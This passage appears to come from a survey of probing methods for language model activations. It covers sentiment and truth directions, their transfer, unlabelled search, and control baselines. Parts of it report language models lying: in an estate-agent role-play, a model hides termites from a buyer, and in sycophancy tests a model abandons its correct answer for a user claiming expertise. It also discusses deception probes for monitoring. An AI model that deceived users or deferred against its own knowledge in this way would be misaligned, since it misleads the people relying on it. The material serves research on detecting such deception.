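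The oracle's sentiment task uses SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The treebank contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. Online workers labelled the tone of each sentence and every phrase within it, which is probably why the oracle's example, "contains no wit, only labored gags", is a fragment. Because phrases are labelled too, the two-label task has 76,961 labels but only 6,920 labelled sentences. The phrase labels are useful for testing readers. If "wit" and "no wit" have opposite labels, for instance, an experimenter can check whether a reader's answers for them also differ.

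Before the current generation of models, researchers already knew that language models encode sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network without sentiment labels to predict the next byte (usually one character) of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted logistic regressions to the network's 4,096 units and found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

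They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At a positive value the network wrote favourable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote mostly unfavourable ones. The network therefore used the unit to generate text.

But a much simpler classifier, which used only words and short runs of words, scored 91.87% on the same IMDB reviews, about half a point less than the sentiment unit. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a classifier of this type scored 95.64%, slightly more than the 95.22% of a classifier using the network's full set of units. Ordinary reviews are so easy to classify that a high score doesn't show whether a method has picked up the reviewer's verdict or only a rough tally of positive and negative words.

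### Removing the sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents sentiment in modern language models. They looked for a direction instead of a single unit because these models spread sentiment over many entries of the activation. Their prompts were simple and contained either positive or negative words, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They used five methods, including logistic regression and the difference of means, to derive a direction from the activations at the adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

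One of the five methods, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that most influences the model's output, rather than the one that best classifies the activations. It does this by swapping the activations' values along a direction between positive and negative prompts. Tigges and colleagues tested the directions on 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews in the Stanford treebank, swapping values in one layer of Pythia-1.4B. The swap reversed the model's prediction 53.5% of the time with the direction from distributed alignment search, 16.8% with the one from logistic regression, and 0.6% with a random direction. Yet in GPT-2 small, the logistic regression direction was slightly better at classifying individual words, at 89% against 86%. A probe can evidently classify sentiment well using a direction that has only a modest effect on the model's output.

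Their main experiment removed the direction altogether. If $u$ is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest way to remove it from an activation $a$ is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

which leaves every other direction unchanged. The model was Pythia-2.8B. It read a review followed by "Review Sentiment:", and its answer was whichever of "positive" and "negative" it gave the higher probability. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy before any change was 100%. The logit difference in the table is the model's margin between the right and wrong answers.

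| What they removed | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, at every token | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| The sentiment direction, at every token | 71% | 62% |
| The sentiment direction, at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Everything specific to each comma, by substituting the average comma activation | 17% | 81% |

Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered the model's accuracy by 38 points. Guessing would score 50%, so this was 76% of the 50 points the model had above chance. Almost half of that loss came from the commas. Replacing the commas' whole activations lowered accuracy about as much as removing only the sentiment direction from them, which suggests that this direction holds most of what the commas contribute to the task.

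Because the starting accuracy was 100%, any disturbance could only lower the score, but the results for random directions show that this didn't cause the loss. The figures come from reviews that contained a comma and that the model already handled well, so commas presumably matter less in reviews generally. The accuracy of 62% also shows that the model had some information about sentiment outside this direction. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, reports the same falls to 62% and 82%.

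A comma has no tone itself, but the model seems to store a summary of the preceding words there. It relies on such summaries more when the information is used further on in the text. In another experiment, Pythia-2.8B was given short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and it predicted how one of them felt about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues altered the activations either at the full stop after each preference or at the words before it. Altering the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of altering the words when no irrelevant text followed the preferences, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text did.

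This helps explain how a reader can recover a review's tone from one activation near the end, even if the words that express it come much earlier. It also means that the best token to read may not be obvious from the text. In "contains no wit, only labored gags", the comma may be a better place to read the verdict on the film's wit than the word "wit".

### Separating positive words from a positive verdict

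Probes on current models can usually recognise the sentiment of ordinary reviews, even when the reviews come from a different source than the training data. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) trained sentiment probes for eight models, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, on Yelp reviews. The probes had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.96 on sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. Deception probes trained in the same way, and also tested on a different source, reached only 0.71 to 0.82. The team also trained simpler probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness, with accuracies from 73% to 95% across the three tasks.

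Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a model could deliberately change a probe's score while repeating a fixed sentence. The scores of their six kinds of probe drifted by tens of points over a conversation, even when the feedback to the model was random. A probe's score evidently depends on what came before the sentence, so an experimenter comparing two reviews should present them in the same context.

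None of these scores shows whether a probe detects a reviewer's opinion or only the tone of the individual words. Negation is the simplest case in which the two differ. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", and measured the sentiment of GPT-2 small's activation at the negated word. In the first layer, "fail" and "doubt" were negative. By the tenth, between 78% and 100% of the words had changed sign, depending on which of five directions was used to measure sentiment. The set of examples is small and the model is old, but the result suggests that the choice of layer affects what a sentiment probe measures. A probe on an early layer may detect the tone of the word, and one on a later layer the tone of the phrase, though both could do well on ordinary reviews.

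Other reviews can rule out more shortcuts.

| Review | Most of the emotive words | Last clause, taken literally | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witty, moving film | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| There isn't a dull or clumsy scene in it | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| I loved it, though the plot is weak and the ending drags | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| I especially enjoyed the moment when the lights came back on | Positive | Positive | Negative |

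A reader that tallies words gets only the first review right, and one that handles negation but reports the tone of the last clause gets only the first two. The third review is mixed, so the reader has to give more weight to "I loved it" than to the complaints that follow. Radford and colleagues suspected that their network had similar trouble with long reviews, because it seemed to focus on the last few sentences.

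The sarcastic review contains no negative words or negation. A probe can classify it correctly only if the activation reflects the implication that the best part of the film was the end. If the probe fails, the experimenter should ask the target model directly whether the review is favourable. A correct answer would show that the model can work out the verdict, but it may do so only when asked, or at a later token than the one the probe read.

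The choice of token matters especially here because the joke isn't complete until the last few words. The oracle's training activations can come from as far back as the word "when", before the review mentions the lights. At that point, even a perfect reader would have good reason to call the review positive.

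## The truth of statements

The wording of a film review is enough to show its tone, but whether a statement is true also depends on the world. Nothing in the wording of "The city of Baghdad is in China" shows that it is false, so a language model can detect this only by combining the sentence with something it learned in training. A probe that could read the result from an activation might reveal when a model states something it has the information to reject. This possible use as a lie detector is probably why researchers have argued so much about truth probes.

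### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

The oracle's truth task is named after the datasets that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built for *The Geometry of Truth*. They wanted statements so simple that a model would almost certainly have learned whether they were true. The last column of the table gives the correlation, where they report one, between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

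| Set | Example | Label | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | False | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True | −0.89 |
| Number comparisons | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False | |
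| Likely text | Ordinary text that ends in a likely or an unlikely word | Likely or unlikely | |

In the false city statements, each country appears in proportion to its frequency among the true statements, so a probe can't succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Other statements join two city statements with "and" or "or". Each half of an "and" statement is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the whole statement is true half the time.

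True statements about cities are more probable than false ones because most text places cities in the correct country. But after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. A probe that only detected probable text would therefore do well on the statements about cities and badly on their negations. The likely dataset provides another check. Its text makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one, so a probe trained on it can learn about probability but not about truth.

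To decide which activation to read, Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between true and false versions of a prompt. Swaps at the end of the statement had a large effect on whether the model went on to call it true. They chose the activation at the full stop, where the model seems to store a summary of the preceding words, as with the commas in Tigges and colleagues' film reviews. The activation at the final word was a worse choice because it sometimes reflected mainly the word itself.

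The choice of token matters even more here than for sentiment. At "is" in "The city of Baghdad is in China", the word "China" hasn't appeared yet, so the statement could still turn out true. Karvonen and colleagues take the oracle's training activations from up to five tokens before the end of a text, so the oracle can't answer some of its training questions about truth from the activation alone. When the activation comes late enough, an oracle could recover "Baghdad" and "China" from it and judge the statement from its own knowledge.

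### The difference between true and false

Marks and Tegmark favoured a difference-of-means probe, which here uses the direction

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A statement's score is $\theta \cdot x$, where $x$ is its activation minus the dataset's average activation. When the test statements come from the training dataset, the score is instead $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$, which adjusts for noise in the activations. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class.

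A made-up example with two-entry activations shows why they didn't simply use logistic regression. True statements start at $(1, 0)$ and false ones at $(-1, 0)$, but something unrelated to truth adds a random multiple of $(1, 1)$ to each. Logistic regression will find a direction like $(1, -1)$, since this cancels the unrelated part and separates the statements perfectly. But truth moves the activation along $(1, 0)$, which is the direction that the difference of means finds. The best direction for classifying statements can therefore be a poor choice for changing what the model does.

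The probes transferred surprisingly well in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Probes trained only on the "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Probes trained on the likely text did well on some datasets, including the translations, but worse than chance on others where true statements tend to be improbable.

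*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain such results. It trains a classifier on words and short runs of words from the statements about cities and their negations, then tests it on negated statements about translations. This classifier scored 50%, while the published probe scored 96% on LLaMA-2-13B and 99% on LLaMA-2-70B. On some other pairs of datasets, the wording classifier scored well below 50%, because wording associated with true statements in the first dataset was associated with false ones in the second.

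The smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, gave weaker results. Its activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, while in the 70B model the two kinds of comparison shared a direction.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affected the model's answers. They gave the model two labelled translations, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". For false statements they added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that the probe would now rate the average false statement like the average true one. Let $d$ be the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect is the share of the gap that the change closes:

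$$\frac{d_{\text{false, shifted}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true statements. The reverse test subtracts $\theta$ from true statements. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B.

| Training data | Probe | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
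| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but the difference of means had a far larger effect on the model, though the two effects were closer in the 70B model. The last row casts doubt on the claim that this direction represents truth, because a direction learned from text with no truth labels closed 70% of the gap, against 77% for the one learned from cities. All these interventions used affirmative translations, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so much of the effect might come from making the model treat a statement as more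 probable. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would help separate truth from probability.

### What else a truth label can track

Probability is only one of the properties that a probe could mistake for truth.

| Property | Why it can go with truth | A test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | People write true statements about simple facts more often than false ones | Negated statements, or training on likely text |
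| Common belief | Researchers choose facts that nobody disputes | Popular misconceptions |
| Something specific to the topic | Within one topic, another feature can have the same pattern as truth | Testing on topics left out of training |
| The word "not" | A dataset may have more true negations than false ones | Equal numbers of true and false negations |

A classifier that appears to detect truth may instead be detecting common belief, which is the hardest alternative to rule out. The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but its labels have problems. Some answers about countries will go out of date, and one question is about whether the model is conscious.

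Balancing the labels keeps a probe from using "not" as a clue to truth, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements can still fail on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that this happened to an early classifier by Azaria and Mitchell when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it.

| Statement | Truth ($\tau$) | Polarity ($p$) | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
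| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Polarity is +1 for affirmations and −1 for negations. The last column is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, even if the sentence denies it. This column equals the truth label in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on affirmations could learn either one. If it learns the last column, it will misclassify both negated statements.

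### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues propose that the activations contain both signals. Their formula for the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ is

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in every dataset. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so for affirmations but points the other way for negations. They find both by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset.

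The formula predicts when a probe will reverse. Among affirmations, true and false statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them uses the direction $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a negated statement, after subtracting the average, is

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the score has the same sign as the truth label and the probe works. If they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negations false and false ones true.

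Bürger and colleagues studied activations from layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When they left one topic out of training, $t_G$ accurately classified that topic's affirmations and negations, while $t_P$ got almost all the negations wrong. Adding statements with "and" or "or" revealed no third direction of similar importance. But after they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so it must have used a feature that correlates with truth within that topic.

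They built a classifier around $t_G$ and compared it with logistic regression. Both scored about 94% on new topics. The new classifier scored 75% on "and" and "or" statements, which neither had trained on, and logistic regression scored 70%. The gap was largest in role-play, where the model might, for example, play an estate agent trying to sell a house with hidden termites to a buyer who asks about bugs. The new classifier was right on 95% of the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This test is small, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, but it does use false statements that the model itself produced.

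*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ for only 9%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. The formula therefore predicts reversal in the early layers, failure around layer 12 and success after that. Roughly as predicted, probes trained on affirmations had an AUC near 0 on negations at layers 4 to 10, and their AUC recovered in the middle layers.

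Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing. Plausibly, the model first computes whether Paris and France are associated and only later processes the "not". GPT-2 small seemed to do something similar with the sentiment of "never fail". A truth probe on an early layer could therefore score almost perfectly on affirmations by detecting such associations rather than truth.

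The general direction also works in a newer and larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) fits it once on Qwen3-32B and applies it unchanged to 15 models, including fine-tuned versions. On 200 new statements, its AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the negative cases, it typically found only half of the positive ones. This would limit its use for monitoring a model whose statements are mostly true.

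The formula also makes true and false exact opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and finds that they are not opposites. If so, a low score for truth is not quite the same as a high score for falsehood.

### Does a truth probe transfer?

A 2024 experiment on Llama-2-13b-chat gave some support to the idea of a shared truth direction. It combined eight probing methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, for a total of roughly 1,500 probes. The datasets covered sentiment, news topics and general knowledge as well as the statements about cities. The experiment compared each probe's accuracy on other datasets with the accuracy a probe could reach when trained on them directly. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of that accuracy. The best probe, which was trained to classify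 texts by topic, reached 93%.

The 80% figure overstates how much a probe keeps, because guessing alone would give it part of its accuracy. If a dataset has two possible answers and direct training gives 90% accuracy, a probe that keeps 80% of this is right 72% of the time. On the chance-adjusted scale, it scores 0.44 and the directly trained probe scores 0.80, so it keeps only 55% of the improvement over guessing. If direct training gives 62.5%, random guessing would also keep 80%, since it is right 50% of the time.

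Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found much worse transfer when they trained a probe on a single dataset. Their logistic regression probe, trained on TruthfulQA, scored 82% on that dataset and averaged 54% on others. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63% on those other datasets. Training the probe on more than 40 datasets together raised its accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task that were not in its training data. Ten examples per dataset were enough for high performance, so the variety of datasets seems to matter more than the number of examples.

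The strongest negative result comes from 2025 research on whether linear classifiers can tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common. When the researchers limited each classifier to a few entries of the activation, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different entries. Mixtures of classifiers didn't overcome these differences.

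This doesn't directly contradict Marks and Tegmark, who gave their model statements it hadn't written. Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of the input and the correctness of the output as separate topics. A model's activations may well encode that a sentence about Baghdad is false without encoding that the model's own answer to a hard question is wrong, so a probe that detects false statements won't necessarily work for detecting wrong answers.

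The form of the input can also limit how well truth probes transfer. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes transferred well to logical variations of simple statements but less well to question-answering benchmarks. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to other formats. Context before a statement can also change the direction that represents its truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that the directions with and without context are nearly perpendicular in early layers and converge in the middle layers.

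Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement to test the effect of instructions. The resulting truth directions had little similarity to those from the statement alone, although different wordings gave similar directions. Probes trained without the instruction often did badly on activations from prompts that included it. When both training and testing included the instruction, however, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities, which they had not done without it. In Karvonen and colleagues' suite, the target model reads the statement with no instruction, so the scores are weak evidence about a model that has been asked to check a claim.

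Another experiment made the statements gradually harder by listing more cities. A probe had an AUC of almost 1.0 on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", but only about 0.75 on lists of five cities. Nearly all of the drop came with the third city. With two cities, the model can check that both are in the country without counting. A probe trained on two-city lists did little better than chance on five-city lists, with an AUC of about 0.6.

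These results could mean that the truth direction works only for recalled facts, as Poulis and colleagues suggest. An 8-billion-parameter model may also miscount the cities, in which case its activations would not contain the correct answer for the probe to find. Comparing the probe's errors with the model's own answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but they leave that for later work.

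### A spectrum of truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that a model has some directions that track truth in general, some that track it in a single domain, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of these directions. If the probe transfers poorly to other kinds, it relied too much on the specific directions, but a general one may still exist.

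Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. Probes trained on any one of the five transferred well to the others but did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted *true* statements as lies because they went against what the user expected.

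A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including both kinds of lying, so one direction can fit them all. This result is weaker evidence that the model has a general concept of truth, since the activations have 8,192 entries and training may have found a direction that happens to combine several specific signals.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) from a measure of similarity between two probes:

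$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The expression equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained for that domain and is nearly always right there, a probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well. The measure is a good summary of which probes agree, but it doesn't explain why.

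### Finding truth without labels

All the probes so far learn from labels that people supplied, so they may learn what people would *call* true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which avoids labels by using pairs of opposite statements. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. For a pair with probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, CCS minimises

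$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because a probe could otherwise make the first term zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

A probe that gets every pair backwards satisfies both conditions just as well as one that gets every pair right. Experimenters therefore use labels at the end to decide which side to call "true", so a probe that is right 30% of the time is scored as 70% accurate. Because this makes every probe's accuracy at least 50%, the proper baseline is a set of random, untrained probes with their "true" sides chosen the same way.

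Random probes can do remarkably well. In one set of experiments they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Choosing the better side doesn't explain much of this. If random directions had nothing to do with truth, the choice would add only about 2.5 points on average with 250 test items. Right and wrong answers must differ so much in those activations that many arbitrary directions pick up the difference. (One of the two models tested had special training in question answering, and random probes may do worse on others.)

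Suppose CCS scores 78% on such a dataset. That is 56% of the way from 50% to a perfect score, but only 12% of the way from 75%. A CCS score of 95% would still be a clear success, since its error rate would be 5%, compared with 25% for the random probe.

The same experiments ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions it had already found, and accuracy fell only slightly on average over 20 rounds. Many directions therefore classify a statement and its opposite consistently, and the method doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses to represent truth. CCS is also less accurate than methods that use labels. In Bürger and colleagues' test on new topics, it averaged 82%, compared with 94% for logistic regression.

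### Truth and belief

Besides the failure on negations, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a signal that correlates with truth in a dataset need not represent what the model believes. It could represent what most people believe, or what is easy to verify. Among statements about the location of Paris, the true ones are also the ones that are widely believed and easy to verify, so a probe for any of these properties would get the same score. CCS can't separate them either, because it looks for a property that changes when a statement is negated, and "most people would agree with this" also changes.

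A probe that learns from number comparisons and then classifies Spanish translations, or that handles new topics and negations, isn't relying on a quirk of one dataset. But Marks and Tegmark accept that their uncontroversial statements can't be used to tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief, and testing more statements of the same kind wouldn't help.

A second reply is that the signal affects the model's output. A belief should affect what its holder says, and shifting activations along Marks and Tegmark's direction did change which statements the model labeled true. That is better evidence of belief than classification alone, though the direction from likely text had a similar effect. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general truth direction made its performance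 slightly worse. So the direction that best fits the idea of a general belief signal may have little to do with how the model produces its answers.

To separate belief from truth, an experimenter needs statements that the model gets wrong. If a model consistently gives the wrong capital for a country, a probe that reads its beliefs should rate the wrong statement as true, while a probe that somehow tracked the facts should rate it as false. Popular misconceptions that the model rejects would separate its beliefs from common opinion. The usual datasets suit this poorly because their makers deliberately chose facts that models get right.

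Ying and colleagues' experiment on flattery comes closer because it starts from the model's own view. They asked Llama-3.3-70B a science or mathematics question, recorded its answer, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. When the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on facts could barely detect these lies, with an AUC of 0.62. On the version of the model from before its chat training, the AUC was 0.74.

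A probe trained on the switched answers themselves detected them almost perfectly, so the activations differ when the model switches its answer. But the model may have been persuaded by the user's claimed expertise, in which case the new answer wasn't a lie. The probe could be detecting deference, even if nothing in the activations indicates that the model still represents its first answer as correct.

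## Controls for what the probe learns by itself

Suppose an activation reveals only which word a model has just read. A probe could still label parts of speech by learning from its training examples that "dog" is a noun and "into" is a preposition. It would also be accurate on new sentences, because they consist mostly of familiar words.

A test set exposes ordinary overfitting. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes often seemed to have learned something from their training examples, but in 72% of these cases they had memorised the examples and did badly on new ones. Memorisation of words is harder to detect because the same words appear again in the test set. Random probes, the baseline for finding truth without labels, don't measure memorisation of words because they learn nothing.

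Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves all the information in a text, a powerful enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from it. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects both what is easy to read from the activation and what the probe learned from its training data.

### Giving each word a random label

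To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang give it a second, meaningless task, which they call a *control task*. For part-of-speech tagging, they start with news text in which every word has one of 45 tags.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they draw a tag at random, with common tags more likely. "Dog" might become an adverb.
2. They give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
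3. They train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. They test it on new sentences and compare its accuracy with that of the probe for the real tags.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

No language model could have learned in advance that "dog" is an adverb, so to do well, the probe has to identify the word from the activation and remember its tag. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo.

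| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units barely changed the accuracy on real tags, but it raised the accuracy on random ones by almost 22 points. The larger probe's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised most of the real tags, not that it did. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units more than tripled selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't raise selectivity, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

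Selectivity also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on grammatical information. If so, the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection because its prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

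The method carries over easily to named entities. An experimenter could decide at random that "Disney" is always a date and "London" always a person. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the method to properties of whole sentences. Most sentences appear only once, so learning a random label for each one doesn't help with new sentences. Any probe's control score will therefore be close to chance, and selectivity will be little more than accuracy minus chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probably has this problem, because its control gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer.

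A control task is also uninformative if the training and test sets have no words in common, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that it shouldn't be used there. Some of the tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) split the data this way. Their control scores were below zero, where zero is the score for always predicting the average, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, the main verbs in the test set never appear as main verbs in training, which already stops a probe from memorising them.

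A better control ties the random labels to whatever the probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gave each position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Compared with this second control, probes trained on the real labels had an AUC that was higher by an average of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so they had learned more than position.

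For statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China", an experimenter could give each city a random label to see how well a probe can memorise which label goes with which city. But this control tests only for the shortcut the experimenter thought of.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

Another control keeps the labels and replaces the target model with an untrained version that has the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does equally well on both models' activations, the target model's training can't explain the score.

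Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that with about 50,000 labelled sentences, a probe on an untrained recurrent network was only 3 points less accurate at part-of-speech tagging than one on the best trained network. On a harder grammatical task with 1,327 tags, the gap was 8 points. With 1% of the labelled data, the probe on the untrained network was less accurate than a table that gives each word its most common tag.

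Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's activations preserved the text in scrambled form, and that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify nearby words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Random processing also tends to keep similar inputs similar. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives this as the reason its search for readable features reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 even on untrained versions of three recent models. The AUC on the trained versions was 0.76 to 0.84.

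Random weights vary from one draw to the next, so a careful comparison needs many untrained copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that seemed to find emotional responses in a dead salmon, uses 100. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of untrained copies}}$$

so a trained model that beats all 100 copies gets $1/101$, or about 0.01. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did.

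The results for truth are very different. Bao and colleagues trained truth probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and the probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for every probe with the trained weights. A review's words reveal much of its tone, so a probe can learn to detect tone from a scrambled copy of them. But a probe can't learn from a few hundred true and false statements about animals the facts it would need to judge new ones.

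A model that fails to beat its untrained copies may still represent the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that most of BERT's layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of that information is already easy to read from the vectors for individual words. When a model does beat the copies, training has made the property easier to read, but the probe may still be relying on a shortcut.

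### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that penalising probes for learning is a mistake. Their argument uses *entropy* ($H$), which measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit.

1. The aim of probing is to find out how much an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$. This reduction is their *mutual information*, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$.
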